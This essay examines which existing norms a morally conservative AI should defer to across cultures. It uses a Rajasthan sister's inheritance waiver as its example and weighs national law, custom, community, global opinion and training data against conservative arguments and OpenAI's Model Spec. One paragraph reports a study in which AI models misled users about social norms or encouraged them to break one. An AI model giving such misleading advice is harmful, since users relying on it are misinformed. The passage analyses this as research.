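# Which Existing Norms Should a Morally Conservative AI Preserve When Cultures Differ?

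## What a presumption for existing norms is and why it needs a reference point

Moral conservatism is a presumption in favour of existing norms, one that strong enough reasons can overcome. The term here does not refer to a party or political programme. Someone who holds the presumption follows the rules of conduct already in force and wants good reasons before departing from them or helping anyone else to do so. A developer may want an artificial intelligence (AI) system to apply the same presumption, because old rules can reflect experience that nobody wrote down and because the system's own moral judgement may be wrong. A morally conservative AI would still help with reform, but it would need stronger reasons to help change a norm than to help keep one.

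Moral conservatism has the same structure as the presumption of innocence in criminal law. The presumption of innocence sets a starting point (the accused did not do it), puts the burden of proof on the prosecution, and requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Moral conservatism starts from a set of existing norms, puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to depart from them, and sets a standard that the reasons for departing must meet. That standard can range from low, where a plausible account of harm is enough to set a norm aside, to very high, where the presumption hardly ever gives way.

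A presumption for "existing norms" has no definite meaning until somebody names a population and a date, because norms are always in force among some people at some time. In the old princely State of Jodhpur, now part of Rajasthan, local custom kept daughters and sisters from inheriting when collateral relatives were alive, according to an older judgment in the case-law database Indian Kanoon. Tamil Nadu, in southern India, changed its law in 1989 to give daughters who were not yet married the same birthright in joint family property as sons. Daughters in Rajasthan did not gain equal rights until a national law in 2005. A presumption for "the existing rule" in 1990 would therefore have put an unmarried Hindu daughter level with her brothers in Tamil Nadu and behind them in Rajasthan. The date matters worldwide too. The World Bank counts 37 economies whose family law treated men and women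 equally in 1970, and 85 in its more recent brief.

### A family settlement in Rajasthan

Suppose a brother in Rajasthan asks an AI agent, a program that can carry out a multi-step task by itself, to draft a family settlement. His sister would give up her share of the family's inherited farmland, and the land would stay with him.

If the family is Hindu, the daughter's legal position comes mainly from *The Hindu Succession (Amendment) Act, 2005*. The Act deals with joint families under Mitakshara law, the school of Hindu law that prevails in most of India. In such a family, certain property belongs to the coparceners, the members who hold an interest in it from birth. The Act makes a daughter a coparcener "in her own right in the same manner as the son", so she takes the same share as a son when the family divides the property and carries the same liabilities. The Act does not affect any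 division that a family completed before 20 December 2004 by registered deed or court decree. India's Supreme Court later held, as DW reported, that a daughter has this right even if her father died before the Act took effect. *Do Inheritance Reforms Work for Women* (Giovarelli and Scalise, 2020) points out, using India as its example, that where a country has separate laws for different religions, or for families that follow custom, a daughter's legal share depends on which law covers her.

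The custom is different. Under *haq tyag*, roughly "sacrifice of right", a person, usually a woman, signs away a claim on ancestral property. The Quint's *Defying Tradition, Women in India Embrace Property Ownership* describes how K Bina Devi's family called her and her sister into the living room days before her wedding. In front of village elders, the two signed their share over to four brothers, and sweets and congratulations followed. The usual justification is that the father pays for a daughter's wedding, so the land should go to the sons, and that a married woman belongs to her husband's family. ActionAid's *Property Rights for Women*, a study of Indian inheritance law and custom, adds that a woman who refuses risks ostracism and a break with her relatives, which casts doubt on how voluntary the signature is. The Quint calls the custom widely practised but gives no figure.

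Local officials have at least occasionally sided with the custom. A tehsildar (a district revenue official) in Digod wrote a letter urging sisters to give up their shares voluntarily. In passages printed in Outlook India's *Rajasthan tehsildar appeals to women to voluntarily give up their rights*, he describes a generations-old tradition in which daughters take nothing from their parents' farmland and draw instead on their in-laws' assets. He also complains of sisters who keep the compensation cheque when the government acquires family land. Women's organisations condemned the letter and demanded his suspension, according to The Leaflet. The Mooknayak's *Rajasthan's Daughters Rewrite Tradition* reports that two families, in Nagaur and Jodhpur, held ceremonies to name girls as heirs. Two families don't show a trend, but they make it harder to describe the custom as one that everyone in Rajasthan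 accepts.

Outside India, equal inheritance is the more common legal rule. Equality Now's *Sex Discrimination in Economic Status Laws* (2024), which draws on World Bank data for 190 economies, counts 41 that prevent daughters from inheriting the same proportion as sons, leaving 149, or nearly four in five, that do not. The exceptions are geographically concentrated. An undated World Bank post lists Afghanistan, Bangladesh and Pakistan among them, along with every country in the Middle East and North Africa except Malta. In DW's *Why women's inheritance reform has stalled across Arab world* (2026), Elham Manea, an adjunct professor at the University of Zurich, explains that sons in the Arab world still generally receive twice a daughter's share because they are expected to provide for their families.

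The count of 149 is generous. Under the rules in the World Bank's *WBL Methodology Workshop*, a country passes as long as its law does not distinguish between sons and daughters. Where different groups live under different personal laws, the data reflect the law for the most populous group, as Our World in Data explains, so the count can miss restrictions on minorities. The OECD also looked at customary, traditional and religious laws, and found 55 countries where such laws give daughters or widows a smaller share than sons or widowers. Its figure includes widows, so the two counts do not measure quite the same thing.

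### Kinds of norm and the five reference points

People use the word "norm" for several of the facts above. Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Compass*, a scheme for sorting norms so that researchers can test AI models against them, define a norm as a shared rule or expectation of behaviour, and note that the word can also mean a group's average behaviour. They separate norms that describe a practice from norms that prescribe one, and norms with the force of law from norms that people pick up informally. For a presumption in favour of existing norms, four things need keeping apart:

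- what people do (many sisters in Rajasthan sign);
- what they approve of themselves;
- what they think others approve of;
- what the law requires.

Bina Devi's story contains all four. She signed, but years later she told her interviewer that women need something in their own name because otherwise they have no security. The worry in the article is that if a woman stands up to her family, relations will break and people will speak ill of her. Since 2005, the law has treated daughters and sons equally. If many women in a village are in her position, the practice can last a long time with little approval, because each of them expects the others to disapprove of a sister who claims her land. An observer who counted only signatures would not see how little the women approve of the practice or why it continues.

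In the strict sense, a norm is a rule of conduct that people in a group follow partly because they expect others to follow it and to approve of following it. A custom is a norm that practice and social pressure keep up, whether or not the law enforces it. What people do can differ greatly from what the law requires. The World Bank's *Women's economic opportunity laws only half enforced globally* (2026) reports the average estimate of enforcement from the legal experts it surveyed, for laws on women's economic opportunities in general, not just inheritance. The Bank now asks experts separately how far public authorities uphold a daughter's equal right to inherit in practice.

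An AI system that presumes in favour of existing norms needs a reference point, meaning a source that determines which norms count as existing. There are five main candidates. The first is national law, the rules that a state has enacted and its courts apply. The second is local custom, the rules that people in a place keep up among themselves. The third is the norms of the user's community, such as a caste, a congregation or a profession. The fourth is global majority opinion, meaning whatever most people in the world would accept. The fifth is training data, the text and human feedback from which a model has absorbed norms, and it applies by default if nobody chooses another.

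Applied to the settlement, they come out roughly as follows.

| Reference point | What the agent would seem to do | Who has to give reasons |
|---|---|---|
| National law | Start from equal shares; draft a waiver only if the sister gives it freely and in proper form | The brother |
| Local custom | Draft the waiver | Whoever objects to it |
| The user's community | Probably draft the waiver, if the brother's relatives expect one | Depends on whose community counts |
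| Global majority opinion | Probably start from equal shares, if opinion resembles the count of laws | The brother |
| Training data | Varies by model; plausibly equal shares and a warning | Usually the brother, though only a test would tell |

The right-hand column shows that the burden of proof shifts from row to row, even though the facts and the commitment to existing norms stay the same. If the reference point is the statute, the waiver is the departure and the brother has to justify it. If the reference point is *haq tyag*, the departure is the sister keeping her land, or an agent delaying the draft. Two developers who chose different reference points could therefore both build a morally conservative system in good faith and get opposite behaviour from it.

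First, someone has to establish that the norm exists. In November 2026, the Jharkhand High Court ruled on a 41-year-old land dispute among the Santhal, a tribal people of eastern India. It held that anyone asserting a Santhal custom that excludes daughters must bring solid proof of it, according to the Hindi-language news outlet Amar Ujala (2026). The court's caution seems justified, given the history of Punjab. The historian Prem Chowdhry writes that the law there came to enforce as custom what the leading men of the landowning castes had claimed the custom was. An AI agent that hears about *haq tyag* from the brother is relying on a similar claim by someone who gains from it.

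The settlement may well satisfy both the statute and the custom if the sister knows what she owns, wants to give it up and signs a proper deed. ActionAid's study notes that state law permits a voluntary relinquishment, but calls the result a legal grey area. Courts in other states have been narrowing what counts as giving up a share. The Chhattisgarh High Court held in October 2026 that a gift of jewellery does not end a sister's right to land, as the news outlet Punjabi Jagran (2026) reports, and Jagran's *भाइयों की खरीदी जमीन में बहन का हिस्सा नहीं* (2026) reports that the Jharkhand court refused to recognise a waiver by oral consent. Neither ruling binds the courts of Rajasthan, but a settlement that rested on the sister having "had her share" at her wedding would look weak in light of them.

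The remaining dispute is mostly about whether she is willing, and even the state does not know how to tell. A senior Rajasthan official told the Thomson Reuters Foundation, in a report carried by The Quint, that *haq tyag* is voluntary, then conceded that in some cases it may not be and asked how anyone could check. The agent knows less than he does, because it has only the brother's request and perhaps some land records. The choice of reference point therefore largely determines what the agent assumes about a woman it has not heard from, and making that choice requires a procedure that the facts of the case do not provide.

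The brother and sister may also belong to different communities, since *haq tyag* itself treats a married woman as a member of her husband's family. She may live in a city, or among in-laws who think a daughter should take her portion. If her in-laws keep the same custom as her brothers, she has another problem. According to the tehsildar's letter, she draws on her in-laws' assets, but The Quint reports that when a husband dies, the property goes to his sons or brothers, and the widow may lose her home. "The user's community" refers to the brother's circle only because he typed the request, and the same rule might have pointed to other people if his sister had asked the agent whether to sign.

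### One default for many sets of norms

A deed-writer in a Rajasthan market town faces a version of this problem too, but only for one district, under one body of law, and with some idea of who the families are. The deed-writer in the next street may lean the other way. A developer's model, however, serves people under many sets of norms at once. Its default, meaning what it does when nobody has told it whose norms to use, applies to the brother in Rajasthan, a family in Morocco, where the law itself gives sons more, and a family in Sweden. A default of equal shares would fit the Indian statute but go against the Moroccan one. If the model instead followed whatever the family said its custom was, the Moroccan heirs would get a draft close to their law, but the sister in Rajasthan would get the waiver.

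Some evidence suggests that models fit some countries better than others. Cheng and colleagues gave three models prompts based on everyday norms from many countries, such as rules about punctuality and polite address, and had other AI models judge the answers. When the prompt did not name the country, Gemini 2 Flash misled users about norms between people, or encouraged them to break one, in 22% of cases, GPT-4o in 15% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 4%. When the prompt named the country, the rate fell to 16% for Gemini, stayed the same for GPT-4o and rose to 7% for Claude. All three did better on Western countries such as the United States and Sweden than on China or South Korea. Developers have since replaced these models, no human experts had checked the AI judges' verdicts, and bad advice about punctuality does far less harm than the loss of a farm. But this unevenness is what we would expect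 if people everywhere get a model with the same habits. If the model misjudges the norm for Rajasthan, it will repeat the mistake for every family there that asks for a settlement, and the families who rely on it have no second deed-writer to disagree.

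## Which norms the arguments for moral conservatism protect

A developer who has to set one default for the brother in Rajasthan, a family in Morocco and a family in Sweden can begin by asking why existing norms deserve protection. Writers on conservatism have given several reasons, and they support protecting different norms. For example, a statute from 2005 has a weak claim to respect if that claim depends on generations of testing, but a strong one from its first day if it depends on parliament's right to enact the statute.

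### Long use

The best-known argument comes from *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), the politician Edmund Burke's case against the Revolution. Burke observed that Europe was flourishing on the day the French completed their Revolution. Nobody could easily say how much of this Europe owed to its old manners and opinions, he wrote, but such causes must have had some effect, and so "we must presume, that, on the whole, their operation was beneficial". When people discard ancient rules of life, he added, the loss "cannot possibly be estimated". The economist Friedrich Hayek refused the label "conservative" but accepted part of this argument. In *Why I am Not a Conservative* (1960), he credits conservative writers with understanding institutions that grew without a designer, including language, law, morals and conventions.

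The argument needs four premises about a norm: people have followed it for a long time, in good years and bad; they noticed when it worked badly and adjusted it; today's conditions resemble the ones in which they tested it; and nobody can fully state what it does. A critic who sees no purpose in the norm may therefore have missed it. For example, a custom that keeps farmland with the sons might once have kept holdings large enough to feed a household, even if the villagers mention only weddings and family honour.

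These premises support old practices among people who live with the results. They give almost no support to a rule derived by averaging the world's norms, since no society has lived by it. They also give little support to a recent statute. The Indian amendment on daughters' shares had been in force for 21 years by 2026, while the tehsildar in Digod claimed that the custom went back generations. But the premises can support old law. Burke's own example is a line of constitutional documents from Magna Carta to the Declaration of Right. He treats English liberties as an inheritance belonging to the people of England, "without any reference whatever to any other more general or prior right".

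Burke's inference is weakest where he moves from "had some effect" to "had a good effect". A society can flourish in spite of some of its rules, and a fact about Europe as a whole can't show that any one of them is good. The premise about adjustment is also often false, because people can correct a norm that hurts them only if they have some say over it. In Bina Devi's family, the sisters lost out, the brothers gained, and the village elders presided. A custom can last for generations this way without anyone finding out whether it works for daughters.

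Hayek complains that conservatives' admiration for free growth "generally applies only to the past", and this changes what the argument protects. If a custom deserves credit because people kept altering it piece by piece, then the two Rajasthan families who held ceremonies to name girls as heirs were doing what earlier generations did. An AI that relied on this argument would have no reason to discourage them.

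### Shared expectations and legitimate authority

A norm can also deserve protection because people have made plans around it. If a country switches from driving on the left to driving on the right, everyone immediately has a strong reason to follow the new rule, even though it has no history, and no reason to follow the old one. Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2022) reprints a related passage from *On Being Conservative*, a 1956 essay by the English philosopher Michael Oakeshott. Oakeshott thought that governing meant upholding the manners of conduct "least likely to result in a frustrating collision of interests", and compensating people who suffer when others ignore those manners.

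This argument depends on people actually expecting one another to follow the norm, having arranged their affairs accordingly, and being worse off if someone departs from it. The relevant population is therefore the people dealing with one another. Two traders can rely on the usage of their trade, and a brother and sister who never left the village may both have planned around its custom. Strangers often share nothing except the law. If the sister has instead moved to a city and borrowed money against the share that the 2005 Act gives her, her expectations conflict with her brother's, and the argument does not determine whose should prevail.

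Expecting something does not entitle a person to insist on it. The brother can predict that his sister will sign over her land partly because she risks ostracism if she refuses, and a prediction that rests on a threat gives him no claim to the land. Even a fair expectation is mostly a reason to give people notice and compensation if the rule changes. The 2005 Act ended the old rule but protected people who had relied on it by leaving completed family divisions of property in place.

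According to the argument from legitimate authority, when a body with the right to make rules for a population makes a rule properly and within its powers, the people it governs have a reason to comply even if they would have voted against the rule. Burke calls law "beneficence acting by a rule" and says that people have a right to live by that rule. This argument favours national law, or whatever other rules a rightful authority has issued. It protects a rule regardless of its age, but only until the rule is repealed, so it leaves more room for reform than the argument from long use. A legislature that overturns an ancient custom is exercising the authority that the argument defends. Hayek values democracy partly as a method of peaceful change.

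The doubtful premise is that a rule in force comes from a rightful authority. Hayek accuses conservatives of complacency about established power, and he thinks what a government is entitled to do matters more than who governs. A junta's decree can be in force, and so can a statute that regulates matters no government should touch, but the argument protects neither unless somebody shows that the ruler had the right to issue it. Village elders can have authority too, but only over people who have some reason to accept it, and the sister may not be one of them.

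### Wide agreement

If people with different histories all arrive at the same rule, their agreement may be evidence that the rule is right. The French mathematician Condorcet worked out in the eighteenth century when a majority deserves this kind of trust. Suppose that *n* people, with *n* odd, each answer a yes-or-no question, that each has the same probability *p* of being right, and that their errors are independent. The probability that the majority is right is then

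P = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* greater than *n*/2,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*. With *p* = 0.6, a majority of 11 people is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. With *p* = 0.4, the same majorities are right about 25% and 2% of the time.

If moral questions have right answers and people are better than chance at finding them, a developer should consult as many people as possible. That favours global majority opinion over the opinion of any village or nation. But the argument also assumes that people judge independently, which is a demanding condition. Many of the legal systems that give daughters a smaller share draw on the same religious law, so they may amount to a handful of separate judgements. The same is true of laws that give equal shares where one country copied another's code.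 Equality Now's count of 190 economies therefore represents far fewer than 190 independent votes. A bias that most lawmakers share is a bigger problem, because it can push *p*, the chance that each judgement is right, below one half, and then a larger crowd is more likely to be wrong.

This is also the least conservative of the arguments, because it gives an agreement formed last year as much weight as one that has lasted a thousand years. Burke, who defended an inheritance that belongs to one people, would have found little value in the argument. Hayek offers it more support. He says that calling an idea un-British or un-German is no real argument against it, and that a vicious ideal is no better because a compatriot thought of it.

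### Attachment to particular things

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias in favour of keeping what is of value, even when something of greater value could replace it. He does not claim that existing things are wiser, more useful or more widely approved than the alternatives. He gives three grounds for the bias. People can value a thing as the particular thing it is, and not just for the amount of value in it. They can value it because of its special relation to them. And they should accept some things as given and stop trying to improve them. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, illustrates the last ground with marriage, arguing that there is something wrong with a person who is always ready to swap a spouse for someone with slightly better features. In a passage that the blog Philosophy, et cetera (2008) quotes, Cohen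 calls conservatism "an expensive taste", because conservatives give up value in order to keep things that have it.

Oakeshott bases attachment on familiarity. The people he describes value the present because they are used to it and fond of it, not because it is old or because they think it beats every alternative. His argument can therefore protect a custom that is only thirty years old, but it doesn't protect a thousand-year-old custom that nobody enjoys. He says the conservative inclination will be weak or absent where the present is "arid", and that it suits someone with something to lose that he has learned to care for, a description that fits Bina Devi's brothers better than it fits her.

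The argument protects whatever a particular people cherishes, even if that people moves. *The Great Eternal Now* (The Tory Imagination, 2013) includes Oakeshott's example of the Masai, who were moved to a reserve in Kenya and gave its hills and rivers the names of the ones they had left. By this argument, a Rajasthani family in London has as good a claim to its customs as its relatives in Rajasthan do. The argument from long use would give the family a weaker claim, because nobody tested those customs in the conditions where it now lives.

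Later philosophers disagree about why attachment gives anyone a reason to preserve things, and Quigley's survey of the dispute shows that the answer affects which norms get protection. Samuel Scheffler thinks that valuing something involves being disposed to preserve it, so a norm would merit protection only if somebody values it. Jacob Nebel thinks that some things are worth caring about for their own sake. If customs are among them, a custom could still merit protection after everyone who valued it had died. Quigley appeals to the pain of losing what we are attached to and to the contentment of people who can accept what they have. He thinks the reason to protect something fades gradually after it is lost. Suppose a legislature abolished a cherished custom last year and replaced it with something equally good. Cohen's version now protects the replacement, a result that Cohen accepted but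 saw as a shortcoming. Quigley's version would still give the old custom some weight, though less each year.

An example from Scheffler raises a problem for Cohen's first ground. A painter may care about particular paintings, not the total amount of art in the world, yet destroy one of her own to make a new one she knows will be less valuable. Caring about particular things does not by itself mean favouring the ones that already exist. *Philosophy, et cetera* suggests that love distorts our preferences in ways that are fortunate but not strictly rational. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) points out that someone who only wants to maximise value can also explain many of Cohen's cases by counting a thing's historical significance as part of its value.

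The comparison with paintings and spouses, however, is the step most open to doubt when the argument is applied to norms. A family can keep a painting without taking anything from anyone, but keeping *haq tyag* means taking land from daughters, who may not share the attachment. Cohen's bias also covers only what has value, so somebody has to judge that the norm has value before the bias applies. An outsider with no attachment of its own, such as an AI system, still has a reason to care, because people suffer when they lose something they value. But it also has to count the harm to daughters who lose their land.

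The table compares the five arguments with the five reference points.

| Argument | National law | Local custom | User's community | Global majority opinion | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long use | Some, for old law that grew out of practice | Strong, if those who bear the costs could change it | Strong, on the same condition | Little | Little |
| Shared expectations | Strong between strangers | Strong if both sides keep the custom | Strong if both sides belong | Little | Little |
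| Legitimate authority | Strong, if the state is legitimate | Some, where people accept the elders' authority | Some, over willing members | Little, since no world legislature exists | None |
| Wide agreement | Some, as one judgement among many | Little | Little | Strong, if the judgements are independent | Little, since writers are not a fair sample |
| Attachment | Some, for a constitution that people love | Strong where people cherish it | Strong where members cherish it | Little | None |

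Training data does badly in every row of the table. The text may record what people have long done or agree on, but then the reason to defer comes from those people's norms, and the text is only evidence of them.

### Two objections: no content and no direction

The American political scientist Samuel Huntington denied that conservatism selects any particular norms. In *Conservatism as an Ideology* (1957), he argued that conservatism is the set of ideas people use to defend any established order when someone fundamentally challenges it, rather than the outlook of the European aristocracy after 1789 or a set of universal values such as order and moderation.

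Huntington begins with a six-point summary of Burke's creed, which includes the claims that institutions contain the wisdom of earlier generations, that long possession gives a rightful claim, and that attempts to cure existing evils usually bring worse ones. The list doesn't specify what kind of institution it defends. Huntington observes that one can ask whether Portugal, Britain or the United States comes closest to the democratic or the socialist ideal, but nobody can say which comes closest to the conservative ideal, because there isn't one. He calls conservatism a positional ideology, meaning that people adopt it because of their position in a conflict and drop it when the conflict ends.

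In Huntington's history, much the same conservative arguments defend very different institutions. In the 1590s the theologian Richard Hooker defended the English church against Puritans who thought human nature depraved. Two centuries later Burke used much the same ideas against revolutionaries who had unlimited confidence in human nature. Burke also defended very different institutions in England, America, France and India. The hardest case is the American South, where political thought drew mostly on Thomas Jefferson until about 1830. Once abolitionists cited the Declaration of Independence against slavery, Southern writers gave up Jefferson and defended slavery with Burke's arguments. The historian Louis Hartz called this a fraud. Huntington disagreed, arguing that Burke's philosophy could defend slavery as consistently as it defended free trade.

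Schliesser (2023), in *Huntington, the woke, and Radicalization*, reads Huntington's conservatism as a second-best strategy for people who want to keep their institutions but cannot count on agreement about the values behind them. The developer of a model used worldwide cannot count on such agreement either, but unlike Huntington's conservatives, it has no obvious set of institutions to preserve.

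The economist Murray Rothbard (1957), in *Huntington on Conservatism*, accepts the definition but asks whether Huntington would equally approve if Soviet Russia, South Africa and Yemen defended their institutions. Huntington replied that the theory can justify any existing institutions, but an individual conservative wants to defend only one specific set, and only until the threat passes. This answer works for a person with one country, but a model that answers both a Moroccan family and a Swedish family has no institutions of its own. It can consistently defend unequal shares for the Moroccan family and equal shares for the Swedish one only if it has a rule that assigns each family to a set of norms, and Huntington's theory does not contain one.

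Hayek objects that conservatism cannot supply a direction. Conservatives can slow a society down, he writes, but since they propose no other destination, others always end up dragging them along a path they did not choose. The conservative position at any time "depends, therefore, on the direction of existing tendencies". In India, for example, a system that presumed in favour of national law would have treated equal shares for daughters in Rajasthan as a departure from the norm in 2004 and as the norm to defend in 2006. It would switch back if parliament repealed the Act.

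That is a serious fault in a political party, which exists to lead a country in a particular direction, but it is less clearly a fault in an AI system. Many developers would rather let the people who live under the norms decide how they change, and a system that adopts those changes after a short delay roughly does that. However, it also adopts changes for the worse.

### The conservative reply

A conservative can answer Huntington that the arguments for preserving norms rest on premises that are true of some norms and false of others. Slavery in the American South was old, but the people it hurt had no power to adjust it, so its age is poor evidence that it worked. Slaveholders had planned their lives around it, but they could count on enslaved people's obedience only because they enforced it with violence. The people who cherished slavery were not the ones it bound. The argument from authority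 supports the slaveholder better, but only if a legislature can have rightful authority over people it completely excludes. Southern writers could borrow Burke's language to defend slavery, but the best reasons for preserving norms don't apply to it.

Rothbard and Huntington both partly support this reply in their 1957 exchange. Rothbard found that some of the creed's six points have content. He noted that the doctrine that hierarchy is inevitable would be radical on an Israeli kibbutz. Huntington excluded Nazi Germany from conservatism because he saw fascism as a permanent attack on stable institutions, and Rothbard took this as a sign that Huntington was judging content after all. Huntington also allowed that people may defend existing institutions because they consider them the best available given their other values, which gives them a test that some institutions will fail.

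The reply creates a problem for the argument from long use, because it is hard to check whether a norm deserves protection if nobody can state what it does. But the argument's premises concern the norm's history more than its purpose. An observer can find out how old a custom is, whom it burdens, and whether those people could change it or leave, without knowing what the custom is for. In Rajasthan, the answers would count against *haq tyag* even if it once served a purpose that everyone has forgotten.

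The conservative arguments only partly answer Hayek. Burke says that the idea of inheritance leaves room for "a principle of improvement", and the argument from long use favours small, reversible changes. Oakeshott even thought that one can consistently be conservative about government and radical about almost everything else (quoted in Liberty Fund's *On Being a Conservative Philosopher*, 2024). These views address how and how fast to change, but not what to change toward.

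Another of Hayek's complaints matters more for an AI with users everywhere: conservatives have strong moral convictions but no political principles for living with people whose convictions differ. The five arguments do not supply such principles. Attachment gives the brothers a reason to keep the custom, but it also gives the sister, if she loves the land, a reason to keep her share, and nothing in Cohen or Oakeshott settles their dispute. Hayek's solution is to tolerate much that one dislikes and not to coerce people over conduct that does not interfere with others' protected sphere. A conservative AI used worldwide would probably have to borrow a principle like this from outside conservatism, and it is unclear whether any such principle is morally neutral.

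A developer is likely to have two motives for building such a system. One is that old rules contain experience nobody wrote down, which supports following old local practice on the conditions above. The other is that the system's own moral judgement may be wrong. That is a reason to defer to somebody, but by itself it doesn't settle whether to defer to a parliament, a village council or a world poll. If a developer appeals to unwritten experience but sets the default to national statute, the system will use a different reference point from the one the argument supports. In Rajasthan, for example, it would draft equal shares even though the argument favours old custom.

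## National law as the reference point

A developer that defaults to national statute can defend the choice with the argument from legitimate authority. Statutes are also easier to look up than customs because they are written down. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, use the term "legal alignment" for designing AI systems to operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. Their survey includes borrowing lawyers' methods of interpretation and using legal institutions as models for controlling AI, but the part that makes law a reference point is about the content of the law. An AI system would follow the rules that would bind a human in its place, even where the statute does not cover software. For example, an agent marketing a product would avoid fraudulent claims, and an agent building a website would respect copyright.

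### From a request to a rule

A system that follows the law has to identify the country, find the rule, apply it to the request, and tell the user how the law affected the answer.

Kolt and colleagues list several connections that could identify the country. Suppose the brother in Rajasthan types his request in Jodhpur, into a Mumbai company's legal-forms app. The app uses a Californian developer's model hosted on servers in Singapore, and his sister now lives in London.

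| Connection | Law it selects here | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Where the system acts | India, where it would file the deed | An online agent can act in several places at once |
| Its servers | Singapore | The provider can move work between data centres |
| Its developer | California | Users everywhere would get the law of one state |
| Its deployer, the company offering the app | India | A foreign deployer would bring in foreign law |
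| The user | India | Users travel, and some hide their location |
| The people affected | India for the brother, England for the sister | They may live under different laws |

Server location is the weakest candidate, because a provider could change which law the agent follows by moving its workload overnight, even if nothing changed for the family. The developer's home law would be simple to apply, but people in Rajasthan have no vote on California's laws. The other connections mostly point to Indian law, and lawyers can use the doctrine of conflict of laws when those connections point to different countries.

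A system could use geolocation, information about the user or deployer, and contracts that name a governing law to identify which countries an interaction is connected to. Kolt and colleagues leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users have the authority to decide which connection determines the applicable law. Unless this is settled, a developer could name a governing law in its terms of service and so choose which country's laws its users have to obey.

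The next step is to find the rule. Kolt and colleagues suggest that the system consult regularly updated legal databases for each jurisdiction while it works. A model that relied on memory could apply a rule that parliament had since repealed. For the settlement, the agent would need the 2005 Act, the court decisions on it, and Rajasthan's rules on land and registration.

Applying the rule requires a method of interpretation. A textualist follows the words of a statute, and a purposivist asks what the legislature meant to achieve. The Indian Act gives a daughter her share and doesn't stop her from giving it away, so a textualist agent could draft the waiver once the sister had agreed in proper form. A purposivist agent might reason that parliament wanted daughters to actually hold property, and might first ask whether the sister's family had pressured her. Both agents follow Indian law, but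 they would treat the sister differently.

People can catch an agent's mistakes more easily if it discloses its assumptions. If the agent tells the brother it assumed that the family is Hindu and that his sister gets an equal share, he or his lawyer can correct any error before anyone signs. Legal systems often require officials to give reasons for their decisions, and Kolt and colleagues think AI systems should give legally valid justifications too.

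Researchers know little about how well current models carry out this sequence. Most existing tests measure legal skills, such as research and reasoning, rather than whether an agent obeys the law while doing other work. The compliance tests that Kolt and colleagues cite are mostly narrow, covering, for instance, the European Union's data protection regulation and its AI Act.

### The case for law

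Kolt and colleagues compare law with the rules that AI companies write for their own models. In a democracy, citizens can lobby legislators, comment on draft regulations and sit on juries, but they have few comparable ways to influence a company's rules. Law is also more precise, because courts have tested it in real disputes. The Indian statute specifies who has a share in the family's farmland and which earlier divisions of property still stand, which the agent could not work out from an instruction to "uphold fairness" and a few illustrative scenarios.

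Lawmaking also includes an accepted procedure for reform, which makes law an attractive reference point for moral conservatism. When legislatures amend a law or courts reinterpret it, a system that follows current law gets the new rule without the developer having to rethink its values. An agent that presumes in favour of the 2005 Act can still help a user draft a petition to repeal it. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that lawmakers often react too late to new technology, and a system that waits for them will also be late.

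These advantages are clearer when law is compared with a company's private rulebook than with custom, because villagers also develop detailed rules out of real disputes and revise them. Law's main advantage in Rajasthan is that the sister can vote for the legislature and appeal to a court, while she has much less influence over the village elders.

Law also leaves many questions open. Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment a "lower bound", to which developers should add other standards. *Position* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026), which argues against training AI to match people's aggregated preferences, cites a count of more than 130 jurisdictions where parents may lawfully hit their children at home. The law there permits a father to hit his child but doesn't require it, so it doesn't settle how an AI should answer if he asks whether he should. The same is true of most questions about weddings,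 manners or the care of elderly parents. A developer that chooses national law as its reference point therefore needs another one for everything the law permits.

### How OpenAI ranks law and custom

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, gives every instruction a level of authority. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them in a conversation. Below them are system rules, which only OpenAI can set, then instructions from developers who build on the model, then instructions from users. Guidelines come last, and context alone can override them. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing.

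The root rules prohibit violating laws. The document also limits localization, the adaptation of one global model to a country's language, law or customs. In OpenAI's own consumer products, localization should never override anything above the level of a guideline, "except as it relates to legal compliance". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) places truthfulness and objectivity at the user level, one step above guidelines. A local custom of deference to elders could therefore make ChatGPT more polite about them, but it could not make ChatGPT slant an account of what they did. A statute could restrict that account, because the limit on localization has an exception for legal compliance.

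OpenAI's localization policy, *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026), allows a local version of ChatGPT to sound different but requires it to give the same facts with the same balance. If a law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, each affected response must state what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. ChatGPT must also identify any information it adds. OpenAI was testing a version for students in Estonia with local curricula and teaching methods, which raises few of these difficulties.

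The two promises conflict when a law suppresses one side of a dispute. If ChatGPT removes criticism of a government and keeps the praise, it changes the balance of facts, even if it labels the omission. The label helps, because a reader who knows that something is missing can look elsewhere. But the reader still doesn't know which facts are missing, and may have no other source.

OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and organized it around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address. The revised version still appears to rank law above custom. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the company's most basic commitments, including the one on localization, unchanged. The order of authority is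 also fundamentally the same, and the description of the root level now puts more emphasis on violations of applicable law.

The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec does include a default on following relevant social norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). However, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) points out that most of the rules remain defaults that users and developers can change. A user can tell the model to ignore a social norm, but not the rule against breaking the law. OpenAI also concedes that its models do not yet fully follow the document.

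In the terms of moral conservatism, OpenAI sets a very high standard for departing from law and a low one for departing from custom. The rule on law is hardly a presumption, because a presumption gives way to strong enough reasons, and a user cannot argue the model out of a root rule even with excellent ones.

### The UAE version of ChatGPT

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is an early test of these rules. In February, Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that OpenAI was working with G42 on a plan involving two products. G42 is an AI conglomerate whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother.

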